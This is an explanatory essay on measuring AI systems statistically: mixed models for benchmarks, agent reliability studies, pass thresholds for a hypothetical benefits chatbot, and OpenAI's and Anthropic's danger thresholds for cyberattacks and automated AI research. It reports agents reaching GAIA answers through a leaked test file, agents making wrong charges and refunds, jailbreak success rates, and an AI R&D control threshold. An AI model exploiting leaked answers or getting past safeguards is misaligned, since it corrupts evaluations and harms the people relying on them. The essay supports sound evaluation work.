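NIST recommends that evaluators state a statistical model openly, and demonstrates one kind, the generalised linear mixed model (GLMM), which biostatisticians and educational testers have used for decades. In a simple form for benchmark data, it reads

log(pᵢⱼ / (1 − pᵢⱼ)) = α + βᵢ + uⱼ, with uⱼ ~ N(0, σ²)

- pᵢⱼ is the probability that model i answers question j correctly. Each recorded answer is a weighted coin toss with this probability.
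- The left-hand side is the log-odds of a correct answer. It turns a probability, which has to stay between 0 and 1, into a number that can take any value. A log-odds of 0 is a probability of 50%.
- α is the baseline, the log-odds for a reference model on a question of average difficulty.
- βᵢ is how much better or worse model i is than the reference model.
- uⱼ is how easy question j is. The model treats it as a random draw from a bell curve centred on zero.
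- σ is the spread of that curve, so a large σ means that the questions differ a lot in difficulty.

The model is "mixed" because α and βᵢ are fixed unknowns while uⱼ is random. Analysts usually make a term random when its levels represent a larger population. *Beyond State-of-the-Art* (2026), for instance, compares language models that answered yes-or-no questions about 200 research papers. It gives each language model and each question a fixed effect and each paper a random effect.

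Suppose α + βᵢ is 1.5 for some model. Its chance of answering correctly is 82% on a question of average difficulty, 38% on a hard question with uⱼ = −2, and 92% on an easy one with uⱼ = 1. Generalised accuracy is the average of this probability over the bell curve of uⱼ. With σ = 2 it is about 72%, ten percentage points below the figure for the average question, because a harder question lowers the model's chance of success more than an equally easier one raises it.

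### Results for 22 models

Keller and colleagues tested the approach on simulated data and on 22 frontier language models, using three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (difficult science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning tasks), and Global-MMLU Lite (knowledge questions in many languages).

On GPQA-Diamond, the GLMM gave about the same estimates of generalised accuracy as simple averaging, with narrower intervals. Averaging over repeated runs gave intervals of intermediate width. The GLMM also estimated how hard each question was for the models. Chemistry questions were harder than physics or biology questions, and the question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to the estimated difficulty. NIST suggests that different things may be hard for people and for models, or that the labels may have been wrong even for people. Either would weaken a developer's argument that a model is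 safe for easy tasks because it passed the questions marked "hard".

The BIG-Bench Hard results best show why it is useful to look beyond the average score. The models scored roughly 83% both on "Penguins in a Table", which has word problems about small tables, and on "Formal Fallacies", which asks whether arguments are logically valid. But their results on any one question varied less from run to run on the penguin task than on the fallacy task, and their results varied more between questions. The penguin task is therefore closer to the example of the steady chatbot, and the fallacy task to the erratic one. NIST used Global-MMLU Lite for the same kind of breakdown by language.

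### When the model misleads

A GLMM gets some of its extra precision from assumptions, so its narrower interval is only as reliable as those assumptions. NIST acknowledges that the method requires more assumptions than plain averaging, but says it also gives evaluators ways to check some of them.

The most doubtful assumption is that the questions are a random draw from a larger population. Benchmark writers rarely choose questions at random. GPQA-Diamond, for example, consists of questions that experts answered correctly and most non-experts got wrong, so it is hard to say what population an interval for "all similar questions" describes. The simple statistical model also assumes that the same questions are hard for every language model, unless the analyst adds a term to let difficulty vary between models.

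The equation above also does not account for guessing. It has a weak model's chance of success on a very hard question falling towards zero, but on a question with four options the chance should not fall much below 25%. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes the usual fix, a three-parameter model with a floor at the guessing rate. Without the floor, an analyst may mistake lucky guesses for ability.

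Near-copies of models can also make a data set look larger than it is. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (2026) analyses the answers of about 1,000 models on a leaderboard, which include only 869 distinct models and 50 combinations of model family and size. The overlap hardly affected estimates of question difficulty, which correlated at 0.99 when calculated separately for two halves of the models. But any statistic that counts models treats closely related models as independent evidence.

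*We Don't Measure AI As Well As We Think We Do*, a summary of the NIST report, recommends GLMMs especially when the benchmark is fairly small, when testers evaluate many models, or when they want to know how hard the items are. An organisation that tests one product before release will probably gain less from them, but it still has to choose between benchmark and generalised accuracy, and it needs repeated runs.

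### Agents, scaffolds and the limits of more tasks

Agents bring a further source of variation. An agent consists of a language model and a scaffold, the software that gives the model its tools and turns its output into actions. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, fitted mixed models to 30,859 agent runs from 22 benchmarks to find out whether rankings would survive a change of tasks or scaffolds. They calculate the reliability of a ranking of models as

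M / (M + T/nₜ + S/nₛ + E/(nₜnₛ))

where M is the variance due to lasting differences between the models, T the variance from models suiting particular tasks, S the variance from models suiting particular scaffolds, and E everything left over. nₜ and nₛ are the numbers of tasks and scaffolds. A value of 1 means that the ranking would stay the same, and a value near 0 means that it is mostly noise.

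Adding tasks does not reduce S/nₛ. If M and S are equal and the testers used two scaffolds, reliability cannot rise above 1/(1 + ½), or 0.67. In the real data, adding any number of similar tasks would have raised reliability by at most about 0.10. Rankings of complete systems, with the scaffold fixed, were very reliable (0.94 to 0.99), but the reliability of rankings of the underlying models ranged from 0.15 to 0.84. A buyer should therefore be wary if a supplier quotes a score that someone else obtained by testing the product's underlying model with a different scaffold.

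### The Princeton study of agent reliability

A complete system's score can be precise without showing how the system's behavior varies from one attempt to the next. The Princeton researchers who commented on NIST's draft benchmark guidance had measured this variation directly. Their comment drew on 14 models released between early 2024 and late 2025 and more than 500 benchmark runs. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), the final version of the work, covers 15 models. The researchers used GAIA, which has 165 research and reasoning tasks, and the airline part of τ-bench, in which an agent handles customers' bookings and refunds. They kept only 26 of the 50 airline tasks because others had found errors in the other 24.

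The study ran every task five times with random word choice turned off where the model allowed it, so most of the remaining variation came from hardware and software. It defined twelve metrics in four groups.

| Group | What the testers did | How it changed in more accurate models |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency (4 metrics) | Compared the outcomes, actions and costs of the five runs | Little progress, and small models often matched or beat large ones |
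| Robustness (3 metrics) | Injected tool faults, changed data formats and reworded instructions, then compared accuracy with the original | Faults and formats caused few problems for most models, but rewording still hurt some |
| Predictability (3 metrics) | Asked the agent how confident it was, then checked whether it had succeeded | Stated confidence matched success rates better, but agents often could not tell which tasks they had failed |
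| Safety (2 metrics) | Had a language model look for broken rules in the transcripts and rate their severity | Fewer violations, with wrong charges and refunds the most common |

Outcome consistency, for example, is the average over tasks of (2p̂ − 1)², where p̂ is the share of the five runs that succeeded. A task with five successes or five failures scores 1, a task with four successes scores 0.36, and a task with three scores 0.04. An agent that always fails is perfectly consistent by this measure because the researchers wanted to separate reliability from ability.

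To calculate safety, the researchers multiply the share of tasks with a violation by the average severity and subtract the product from 1, much like the probability-times-magnitude formula for risk. On Princeton University's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* page, OpenAI's model has a safety score of 0.96. It committed violations in about 6% of tasks, with an average severity of 0.6 on a scale where 1 is the worst. An airline reassured by the score might still be alarmed by the violation rate. The researchers leave safety out of their overall reliability score because averaging would hide rare disasters.

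Reliability rose much less than accuracy. In Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, accuracy ranges from 17% to 80% across the 15 agents, while overall reliability ranges only from 0.69 to 0.87. One agent that solves 28% of tasks has a reliability of 0.76, slightly higher than that of another agent that solves 53%. The newest models in the final version, which include GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7, were clearly more accurate than earlier ones, but on GAIA neither GPT-5.5 nor Opus 4.7 was more reliable than its predecessor. Results also depend heavily on the task. Princeton's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5 lists a consistency of 0.84 on the airline tasks and 0.61 on GAIA.

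The gap between the trend lines for accuracy and the reliability index is weaker evidence than the low consistency figures. The two measures are on different scales, and most agents were already near the top on two of the three robustness metrics, which leaves the index less room to rise. The sample is also small. If the 26 airline tasks represent a larger set of similar tasks, the margin of error around GPT-5.5's 79.5% accuracy is roughly 14 points either way. Rabanser and colleagues list as limitations that they used one scaffold per benchmark and relied on a language model to judge safety.

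The study also needed corrections. Outside readers noticed that the preprint's formula for outcome consistency gave zero to every task without a unanimous result, so four successes out of five counted the same as three. The team also found that agents could reach the GAIA answers through a file in the test environment and through copies online. It fixed these faults and reports that the general trend held. The comment to NIST came before the corrections, so anyone citing its findings on consistency should use the final paper.

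In that comment, Princeton University researchers asked NIST for six changes to the draft:

1. List reliability alongside capability as a standard objective of evaluation.
2. Help evaluators judge whether a benchmark allows repeated runs and varied conditions.
3. Make reliability a principle of test design, with repeated runs, altered inputs and questions about confidence.
4. Cover the split between sources of variation, and the worst outcomes as well as the average.
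5. Treat the release of transcripts as a precondition for evaluating safety and compliance.
6. Warn readers not to take accuracy for reliability.

Repeated runs seem the most useful of these, because no later analysis can recover the run-to-run variation without them, but five runs cost about five times as much as one. The survey *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) adopts the four Princeton groups and argues that agents with memory or access to outside systems also need tests of recoverability and governability.

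### How small errors multiply

Inconsistency matters more in long tasks. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, it will complete a 20-step task without a mistake 82% of the time (0.99²⁰), and a 50-step task 61% of the time. At 95% per step, it completes 20 steps only 36% of the time. These figures assume that mistakes are independent and that the agent never fixes one. Agents sometimes do fix their mistakes, so the figures probably underestimate how often a good agent with time to check its work would succeed.

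Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, applies the same reasoning to the evaluation itself. An agent evaluation often has three layers: somebody or something generates the tasks, a language model plays the user, and a grader decides whether the agent succeeded. Caban proposes that the validity of the whole is at most the product of the validity of the layers:

V ≤ V₁ × V₂ × V₃

If task generation loses 30% of the valid signal, simulation 20% and grading 25%, what remains is 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.75, or 42%.

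Caban calls this a heuristic, not a theorem, and it should not be used to discount actual scores. The three quantities have different units (one is a share of suitable tasks, another a measure of agreement between graders), so their product has no exact meaning. The published inputs are also rough. For τ-bench, Caban sets V₁ at 0.62 because agents that did nothing passed 38% of the airline tasks. V₂ is 0.88 for speakers of Standard American English and 0.80 for speakers of African American Vernacular English, based on a comparison of simulated and real users on retail tasks. The first two layers would then leave about 55% and 50%, but these figures combine results from airline and retail tasks. Caban gives no V₃, and so no total, for any of the benchmarks examined.

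The evidence about individual layers is more useful than the formula. Success rates moved by up to 9 percentage points when researchers changed the language model that played the customer. In another study that Caban cites, agreement between two human graders was 0.84 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement with the human graders was 0.05 for a program that searched answers for certain words, 0.57 for a single language model, and 0.43 for a panel of three language models.

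### Precise answers to the wrong question

Statistical analysis can determine whether 0.6% is distinguishable from 1%, whether a new version of the chatbot is worse or just had an unlucky run, and whether to spend the next month's budget on more questions, more runs or more graders. Answering these questions about precision requires assuming that each recorded "right" or "wrong" means what it should.

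Suppose the agency has an automated grader mark 10,000 answers, of which 100 are seriously wrong. The grader catches 90 of them and also flags 2% of the 9,900 acceptable answers, which adds 198 false alarms. The agency reports an error rate of 2.9%, with a 95% interval of about 2.6% to 3.2%, although the true rate is 1%. Marking 100,000 answers the same way would narrow the interval but leave the estimate near 2.9%. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) splits the variation in scores among systems, items, judges and runs to make the general point that when a judge favours particular systems, only adding judges reduces that error, however many items there are.

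Repeatability doesn't protect against grading errors either. Caban gives the example of a rule that marks any answer to "What is the capital of France?" as correct if it contains "Paris". The rule accepts "Paris is not the capital; Madrid is" every time, so repeated runs would show no variation in the grading. The agency would find the fault only by having a person who knows the answer read a sample of the accepted and rejected answers.

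## What a pass mark proves and how the choice of threshold changes it

Suppose the experts graded all 500 of the benefits chatbot's answers correctly, so the count of 3 serious errors is right. That is an error rate of 0.6%, which is below the agency's limit of 1%. Whether the chatbot passed depends on what the agency meant by its limit. If the limit allows at most 5 serious errors in 500 test questions, the chatbot passed. If the chatbot's true error rate has to be below 1%, the agency doesn't yet know whether it passed.

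The agency is concerned only about error rates that are too high, so it can use a one-sided upper bound instead of a two-sided confidence interval. The 95% upper bound is the true error rate at which a result this good or better would occur only 5% of the time. For 3 errors in 500 questions, this bound is about 1.5%, well above the limit.

Answering 299 questions without a serious error would show, at the same level of confidence, that a chatbot's rate is below 1%. A chatbot with a true rate of 1% would do this slightly less than 5% of the time (0.99²⁹⁹ ≈ 0.0495). With 3 errors, the test would need about 775 questions to support the same claim. The agency already has 500, so it might ask another 275, but a chatbot with a true rate of 0.6% would answer all of those without a serious error only about one time in five. The agency should also fix the number of questions in advance, because extending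 a test only when it dislikes the result gives the chatbot a second chance, which the 95% figure does not allow for.

### False passes and false failures

A false pass occurs when a system worse than the limit passes the test, and a false failure occurs when a system better than the limit fails. The agency could apply either of two rules to its 500 questions. Under the count rule, a chatbot passes if it makes at most 5 serious errors. Under the confidence rule, it passes if the 95% upper bound on its serious error rate is below 1%. This allows at most 1 error, because 2 errors give a bound of about 1.3%. The table gives the chance of passing under each rule.

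| True rate of serious errors | Passes the count rule | Passes the confidence rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | almost always | 91% |
| 0.5% | 96% | 29% |
| 1% | 62% | 4% |
| 1.5% | 24% | 0.5% |
| 2% | 7% | 0.05% |

A supplier could truthfully describe either rule as "a 1% threshold", yet they give very different results. A chatbot with twice the permitted error rate passes the count rule about 7% of the time and almost never passes the confidence rule. But a chatbot with a true error rate of 0.5%, half the limit, also fails the confidence rule about 71% of the time.

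Retakes make false passes much more common. If the supplier may make five independent attempts and needs only one pass, a chatbot with a true rate of 2% passes the count rule about 29% of the time (1 − 0.935⁵). Attempts are independent if each uses a fresh set of questions, or if the chatbot's answers vary a lot from run to run. If the chatbot always gives the same answers, repeating the same 500 questions doesn't change the result. A buyer who sees a pass should ask how many attempts there were, because the certificate doesn't show this.

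With 500 questions, the agency can reduce one kind of mistake only by accepting more of the other, but a larger test reduces both. With a little over 3,100 questions and a limit of 22 errors, a chatbot with a true error rate of 1% would pass about 5% of the time, and one with a true error rate of 0.5% would fail about 5% of the time. The experts who grade the answers would have more than six times as much work.

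### How sure the agency needs to be

The better rule depends on how many bad chatbots suppliers submit and how serious each kind of mistake is. Suppose half of the chatbots on the market are bad, with a true rate of 2%, and the other half have a true rate of 0.5%. If each chatbot gets one attempt under the count rule, about 6% of those that pass are bad. That share falls to under 2% if only a fifth of the chatbots on the market are bad. If half are bad and every supplier gets five attempts, it rises to 22%.

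Decision analysts weigh such probabilities against the harm each mistake would do. Suppose releasing a bad chatbot does 20 times as much harm as holding back a good one. The agency should then release a chatbot only if the probability that it is bad is below 1/21, or about 5%. With the same test and rule, a single pass would justify release in the market where a fifth of the products are bad, but not in the market where half are.

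Agencies rarely have good figures for either quantity, but anyone who picks a pass mark makes assumptions about both. Writing down a rough estimate at least lets outsiders dispute those assumptions.

### Where the limit comes from

None of this explains why the limit should be 1% rather than 0.1% or 5%, a choice the framework leaves to the organisation. In the Playbook, NIST advises organisations to define acceptable limits, for example on the distribution of errors, and to plan what they will do when a system exceeds them. A limit can come from several sources, and each supports a different claim.

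Experts can set the pass mark. William Angoff of the Educational Testing Service described a method for exams in 1971. Each expert imagines a barely competent candidate and estimates the chance that this candidate would answer each question correctly. Each expert's estimates add up to a pass mark, and the examiners average these marks. For the chatbot, the experts might imagine a barely competent caseworker. A pass then supports the claim that the chatbot did at least as well on these questions as the experts think a minimally acceptable adviser should. The method suits people better than chatbots, because a caseworker who handles hard appeals correctly can usually handle easy ones too, and a chatbot might not.

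A human baseline compares the chatbot with real caseworkers instead of an imagined one. If caseworkers make 6 serious errors on the same 500 questions and the chatbot makes 3, that is weak evidence that the chatbot is better, because if the two were equally good, their 9 errors would split at least this unevenly about half the time. The comparison is also unfair if caseworkers normally have the claimant's file open but took the test without it. Even a sound comparison only shows that the chatbot is no worse than current practice, which may be unacceptable.

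The previous system is an easier standard to use, since the agency can run the same questions on both versions. Meeting that standard justifies replacing one version with another, but not having either. And if the agency lets each update be 0.2 percentage points worse than the last, the rate could rise from 0.6% to 1.6% in five updates.

A legal limit has an authority that an agency's own choice lacks, and it is the same for every supplier. But lawmakers may have written it for a different purpose. For example, a cap on wrongly paid benefits applies to money the agency paid out, so that figure would not include someone who never applied because of bad advice.

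A limit that follows from a stated risk tolerance has the most direct justification under the NIST framework, which asks organisations to compare residual risk with tolerance. It is also the most work. Take the tolerance of 10 lost payments a month. The chatbot answers 40,000 questions a month, caseworkers catch five in every six serious errors, and every error they miss costs a household a payment. The highest acceptable error rate is then

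10 / (40,000 × 1/6) = 0.15%

The agency's 1% limit was nearly seven times the 0.15% it needed. Its 500-question test could not have shown a rate that low, because even with no serious errors the upper bound on the rate is 0.6%. Showing that would take about 2,000 questions with no serious errors.

### Scale and severity

The acceptable error rate falls as use grows. If the chatbot answered only 4,000 questions a month, the same tolerance would allow an error rate of 1.5%, and 3 errors in 500 would almost be enough to show that the chatbot meets it. At 400,000 questions a month, the limit would be 0.015%, and the agency would need to test about 20,000 questions without an error. The same test result therefore gives a national ministry much weaker evidence than it gives a town council.

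The severity of the errors matters just as much. All 3 might be small understatements of a weekly payment, or one might be a false statement to a family facing eviction that it had no right to appeal. NIST (2023) writes that measurement should account for some failures causing greater harm than others. The agency could do this by setting separate limits, such as 1% for errors that delay a payment and 0.05% for errors that could make someone lose their home.

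The agency would need about 6,000 ordinary questions without such an error to show a rate below 0.05%. It would need fewer if it chose questions where the error is likely. If 2% of residents' questions concern eviction, and errors that make someone lose their home occur only there, an overall rate of 0.05% is the same as a rate of 2.5% on eviction questions. The agency can show that with 119 eviction questions and no such error. This works only if the agency has guessed correctly where the dangerous errors are, so it should still check a sample of other answers.

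### Averages that hide a weak characteristic

Organisations often average several scores and apply one pass mark to the result. Suppose a chatbot scores 95 out of 100 on six of NIST's seven trustworthiness characteristics and 40 on the seventh, privacy. Its average is about 87, which would pass a mark of 85, but NIST's warning that trustworthiness is only as strong as its weakest characteristic implies that it should fail.

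Overall rankings of models can mislead in the same way. Suppose a testing firm ranks models by their average score on ten tests, one of which measures how often a model guesses instead of admitting that it does not know. The second-ranked model guesses on 60% of the questions it cannot answer correctly, and the eighth-ranked model on 10%. An agency that chose between these two by overall rank would get the one that guesses more, even though a confident wrong answer is usually worse for a claimant than advice to ring the office.

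The 60% covers only the questions that the model didn't answer correctly, so it is not an error rate either. If the second-placed model answers 95 questions out of 100 correctly and guesses on 60% of the other 5, it gives 3 wrong answers. If the eighth-placed model answers only 60 correctly and guesses on 10% of the other 40, it gives 4. The agency would need to know both how often each model is right and how often it guesses, preferably from questions about benefits.

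The alternative is to set a separate pass mark for each characteristic. This prevents a good score from hiding a bad one, but it also makes a good system more likely to fail overall. If such a system has a 5% chance of failing each of seven independent tests, it has about a 30% chance of failing at least one. Separate marks are not sufficient either. NIST says that addressing the characteristics individually will not ensure trustworthiness, because there are usually trade-offs between them, and that some matter more than others in a given setting. An agency running a benefits chatbot would find it hard to justify accepting a privacy failure in return for polished explanations, but it might reasonably accept slightly lower accuracy in return for much better privacy.

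### OpenAI's "Critical" rating

Developers of the most capable models set thresholds for dangerous abilities and plan to strengthen their safeguards when a model reaches one. The serious mistake is to judge a dangerous model to be below the threshold.

The highest such level in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks, is "Critical". A model reaches this level for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of all severity levels in many hardened, real-world critical systems without human help. It also reaches it if it can devise and carry out new strategies for complete cyberattacks on hardened targets, given only a general goal. The definition has no numbers, so somebody has to decide how many systems are "many" and how well defended a "hardened" target is.

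OpenAI rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, "High", one level below Critical. Before releasing the first Astra model, it wrote that preliminary results were too strong to rule out Critical. This resembles the confidence rule for the chatbot, because doubt counts against the product. The approach is sensible for a danger this large, but a developer that applied it strictly would sometimes put expensive safeguards on a model that didn't need them.

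On 1 December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, published an outside test of the same ability in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Zero Energy is a cyber range, a simulated company network that a model tries to break into. AISI's earlier ranges simulated small, undefended networks, and even those were difficult for models for a while. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* records that a version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved one of these ranges in 6 of 10 attempts and another in 3 of 10. Zero Energy has stronger security and no deliberately planted way in.

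*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI spent five months designing, building and securing the cyber range with the security firm SpecterOps. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 runs, with a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168. GPT-6 Astra solved it in all 11 runs that finished, with medians of 42.6 hours and $429. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. AISI said the results support OpenAI's view that both Astra models meet the Critical threshold.

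The conditions of the test matter for what the result supports:

- AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards, and it used a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra.
- No security team was watching the network, as Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out.
- A setup error gave the model a head start.

Switching off the safeguards is right for a threshold about ability, because such a threshold concerns what the model could do if somebody got around them. The head start and the lack of defenders made the task easier than an attack on a well-run company would be. Twelve successes in 12 runs put the model's true success rate on this network, under these conditions, above about 78% with 95% confidence. The runs are good evidence that the model wasn't just lucky, but much weaker evidence of how it would do on other networks, because all twelve used the same one.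 Similarly, asking the benefits chatbot one question twelve times would reveal little about how it would answer the other 499.

The result is therefore good evidence for the second part of OpenAI's definition, the complete attack on a hardened target, but weaker evidence for the first part, which requires "many" real systems. Another outside test, described in Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, adds a little evidence for the first part. It has 226 challenges that use real systems, of which GPT-6 Astra solved 86 and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. So GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 100% of its completed runs on one hacking test and solved 38% of the challenges on another. A percentage threshold that makes sense for one test would be useless for the other, and whether 38% is alarming or reassuring depends on how hard the challenges were.

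Neither test measures the residual risk from the version that the public can use. For that, OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests on its cyber jailbreak tests, in which testers try to trick the model into giving forbidden help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement, but an attacker can try again. If ten attempts each had an independent 8.5% chance of success, at least one would succeed about 59% of the time. Real attempts are not independent, and OpenAI also monitors accounts and restricts those it considers risky, so the actual chance could be much lower or higher and can't be worked out from the refusal rate alone.

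### Anthropic's AI research threshold

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets a threshold for the danger that AI might speed up AI research beyond people's ability to control it. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes two ways to reach the threshold. Anthropic reaches it if it has a model that could replace all of its research staff at a competitive cost. It also reaches it if it will "observe or expect" progress in AI abilities at twice the baseline pace, and the automation of research plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the doubling.

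Anthropic's threshold contains a number, unlike OpenAI's, but whether progress meets it depends on several choices. Anthropic compares the current pace both with the pace it would expect without much help from AI and with the fastest extended progress it saw before AI contributed. Suppose a capability index rose by 10 points in an average year and by 12 in the best period, and now rises by 21. Progress has more than doubled compared with the average year, but not compared with the best period. The result also depends on which models are included. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that including recent internal models raised one estimate of the speed-up from about 1.7 to about 1.9.

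METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has reviewed Anthropic's evidence several times. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. A survey of how staff used the models was weak evidence, partly because of the small sample and how Anthropic framed the questions. In its August report, Anthropic said leading indicators pointed to a speed-up of less than a factor of 2.

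METR published two further reviews on 5 November. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), it agreed that the mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Zinner reports that METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from figures in the private version of Anthropic's report, and that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the threshold had not been crossed by then. The other review, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), covered more recent progress. According to Mowshowitz, it put the speed-up at about 2, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3. If the July figure was even roughly as uncertain, 1.97 could not be distinguished from 2.

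On 9 November, Anthropic published a system card, its report on a new model, for Claude Mythos 5.2. It said it did not consider that model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The next day, Anthropic stated in an amended share prospectus that the company had met the threshold. It said it based this conclusion on its overall rate of progress and what it expected of future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since the first is about a single model and the second is about where the research is going.

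A company has good reason to take its forecasts into account, because a benchmark trend can only show faster progress after the research behind the new models is finished. A company that waits for the trend decides too late. If a late decision is much worse than an early one, it makes sense to act on weaker evidence. But outsiders can't check a forecast the way they can check a score. METR states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, and Zinner notes that this included forecasts for future models. Anthropic also didn't say in the prospectus which models it had in mind or how much acceleration it expected from them.

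Others think the public evidence is already sufficient. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concludes from METR's assessment and Anthropic's policy that observed progress had crossed the threshold. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see its unredacted version. The disagreement is partly about the evidence and partly about what the policy's wording requires, and more data would resolve only the disagreement about the evidence.

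Crossing the threshold also has milder consequences than the word "threshold" suggests. Zinner describes Anthropic's plans to record critical development activity, look for security threats from people and AI systems inside the company, and test safeguards and alignment more thoroughly. Anthropic's policy separates these plans from stricter recommendations for the whole industry, which the company says it cannot commit to following alone.

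### For and against fixed thresholds

The main argument for fixing a threshold before the test is that the organisation cannot then adjust it to suit the result. Anthropic's experience shows why this matters. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the first version of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, defined levels of ability and the safeguards each required, and that Anthropic committed to pause if it could not put those safeguards in place in time. The company replaced this with a substantially different version in February 2026, and Anthropic (2026) lists four more versions between April and July.

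Some of these changes were clarifications. In April, Anthropic reworded the research threshold because readers had found the definition unclear. Others changed what a threshold covers. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons used to cover AI that could "significantly help" dangerous people. It now covers AI that could "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. Anthropic says its models may give such people significant help but do not meet the new threshold. The new wording may well describe the danger better, but a reader who knows only that the models are under the threshold would not know that they might have been over the old one.

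In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz expects that when a model technically crosses a threshold in a way that seems harmless, developers will normally change the threshold or find a way to ignore it, but argues that they should honour it anyway. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post about the February version, Karnofsky expects some people to be upset by the move away from "hard commitments", but notes that Anthropic could always revise the policy.

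Fixed thresholds also let a buyer compare suppliers. If ten suppliers are all allowed at most 5 serious errors on the same 500 questions, the buyer does not have to study ten different definitions of "serious". However, when a supplier with 4 errors passes and one with 6 fails, the difference is due to chance as much as merit.

The first objection to fixed thresholds is that they turn a small, uncertain difference into a large one. Five errors and six errors are nearly the same result, as are 1.97 and 2, but in each pair one passes and the other fails. Reporting the score and its upper bound alongside the verdict would help, and takes no extra effort.

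The second objection is that people who know the threshold may aim for it. Suppose a supplier builds five versions of its chatbot, all with a true error rate of 1.5%, tests each on a fresh set of 500 questions and submits the best result. At least one version will pass the count rule about 75% of the time. If the agency then tests the chosen version on 500 new questions, that version will pass only 24% of the time. The agency can remove most of this advantage by withholding its final test until the supplier has chosen a version. The supplier could still make the chatbot refuse difficult questions, so the agency also needs a limit on refusals.

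The agency could keep a fixed threshold and avoid some of the false precision by allowing three verdicts. If a product makes 0 or 1 serious errors on 500 questions, the agency can conclude with 95% confidence that the true rate is below 1%. If it makes 10 or more, the agency can conclude with the same confidence that the rate is above 1%. Anything from 2 to 9 is undecided, and the agency then runs a larger test, with a size and pass mark it wrote down in advance. The chatbot, with 3 errors, would be undecided. Suppliers will dislike this rule because many good products will need the larger test, and an agency in a hurry will be tempted to treat "undecided" as a pass.

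## Audits of what benchmarks measure

A larger test would require thousands of questions, with experts to grade the answers, so the agency may be tempted to use a public benchmark instead. Many benchmarks are named after terms in the NIST framework, such as "safety", "bias" or "robustness". Researchers have checked in two ways whether benchmarks measure what their names suggest. Some read the papers that introduced the benchmarks and record how the makers chose and defended their questions. Others run many models on many benchmarks and look for the patterns that should appear if the names are accurate.

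### Definitions, samples and error bars

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed papers on 445 language model benchmarks. They began with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences through 2024. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and a language model picked out 522 that seemed relevant. A team of 29 experts read the 522, kept 445 and answered the same questions about each.

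Most of the papers (78.2%) defined what their benchmark measured, but the reviewers judged 47.8% of those definitions to be contested, so only about 41% of the benchmarks had a widely accepted definition. Benchmarks for "harmlessness" often had contested definitions. When a benchmark's definition is contested or missing, two readers could take the same score as evidence for different things.

The choice of questions was often weak as well. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and 12.3% took all their questions from data that was easy to get. Bean and colleagues give the example of questions from AIME, an American mathematics contest that bans calculators. Its questions use numbers chosen to be workable by hand, so a model's score on those questions would not predict how well it handles large numbers.

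Only 16.0% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when they compared models. The other 84% gave readers no statistical basis for judging whether a two-point lead was more than luck. Just over half (53.4%) gave some evidence of construct validity. About a third compared the models with people, and about a third compared the benchmark with a more realistic setting.

Some of these figures are more reliable than others. When two reviewers coded the same 46 papers, their average agreement was 0.524 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Reviewers can fairly easily see whether a paper contains a statistical test, but whether a definition is contested is a matter of opinion. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without a conference paper, and everything since 2024.

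A test may be good even if the paper describing it offers no evidence of validity. Bean and colleagues examined GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics word problems. They found no error analysis, and they saw signs that models had seen some of the questions in training, but they still consider the benchmark "generally valid" for school mathematics. They object to treating the score as a measure of logical reasoning in general.

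*Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025), a review from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, covers about 100 publications from 2014 to 2024 on the limits of benchmarking. It reports that studies have repeatedly found weaknesses in benchmarks that the field regards as the best available. Caban surveyed 55 papers on agent evaluation and found that 26 gave no measure of agreement between graders that corrects for chance. Caban picked the papers by hand to illustrate known problems, so 26 in 55 is not an estimate for the whole field.

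### Risks with few or no questions

A well-made benchmark can still miss the risk an organisation cares about. In *Bench-2-CoP*, Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) tried to measure such gaps. They collected 194,955 questions from six benchmarks and had a language model label each question with the abilities and tendencies it tests. The labels came from the code of practice for the EU AI Act, which lists 13 abilities and 9 tendencies that can contribute to large-scale risks. On 597 questions that experts had also labelled, the model's agreement with the experts was 0.75 for abilities and 0.82 for tendencies.

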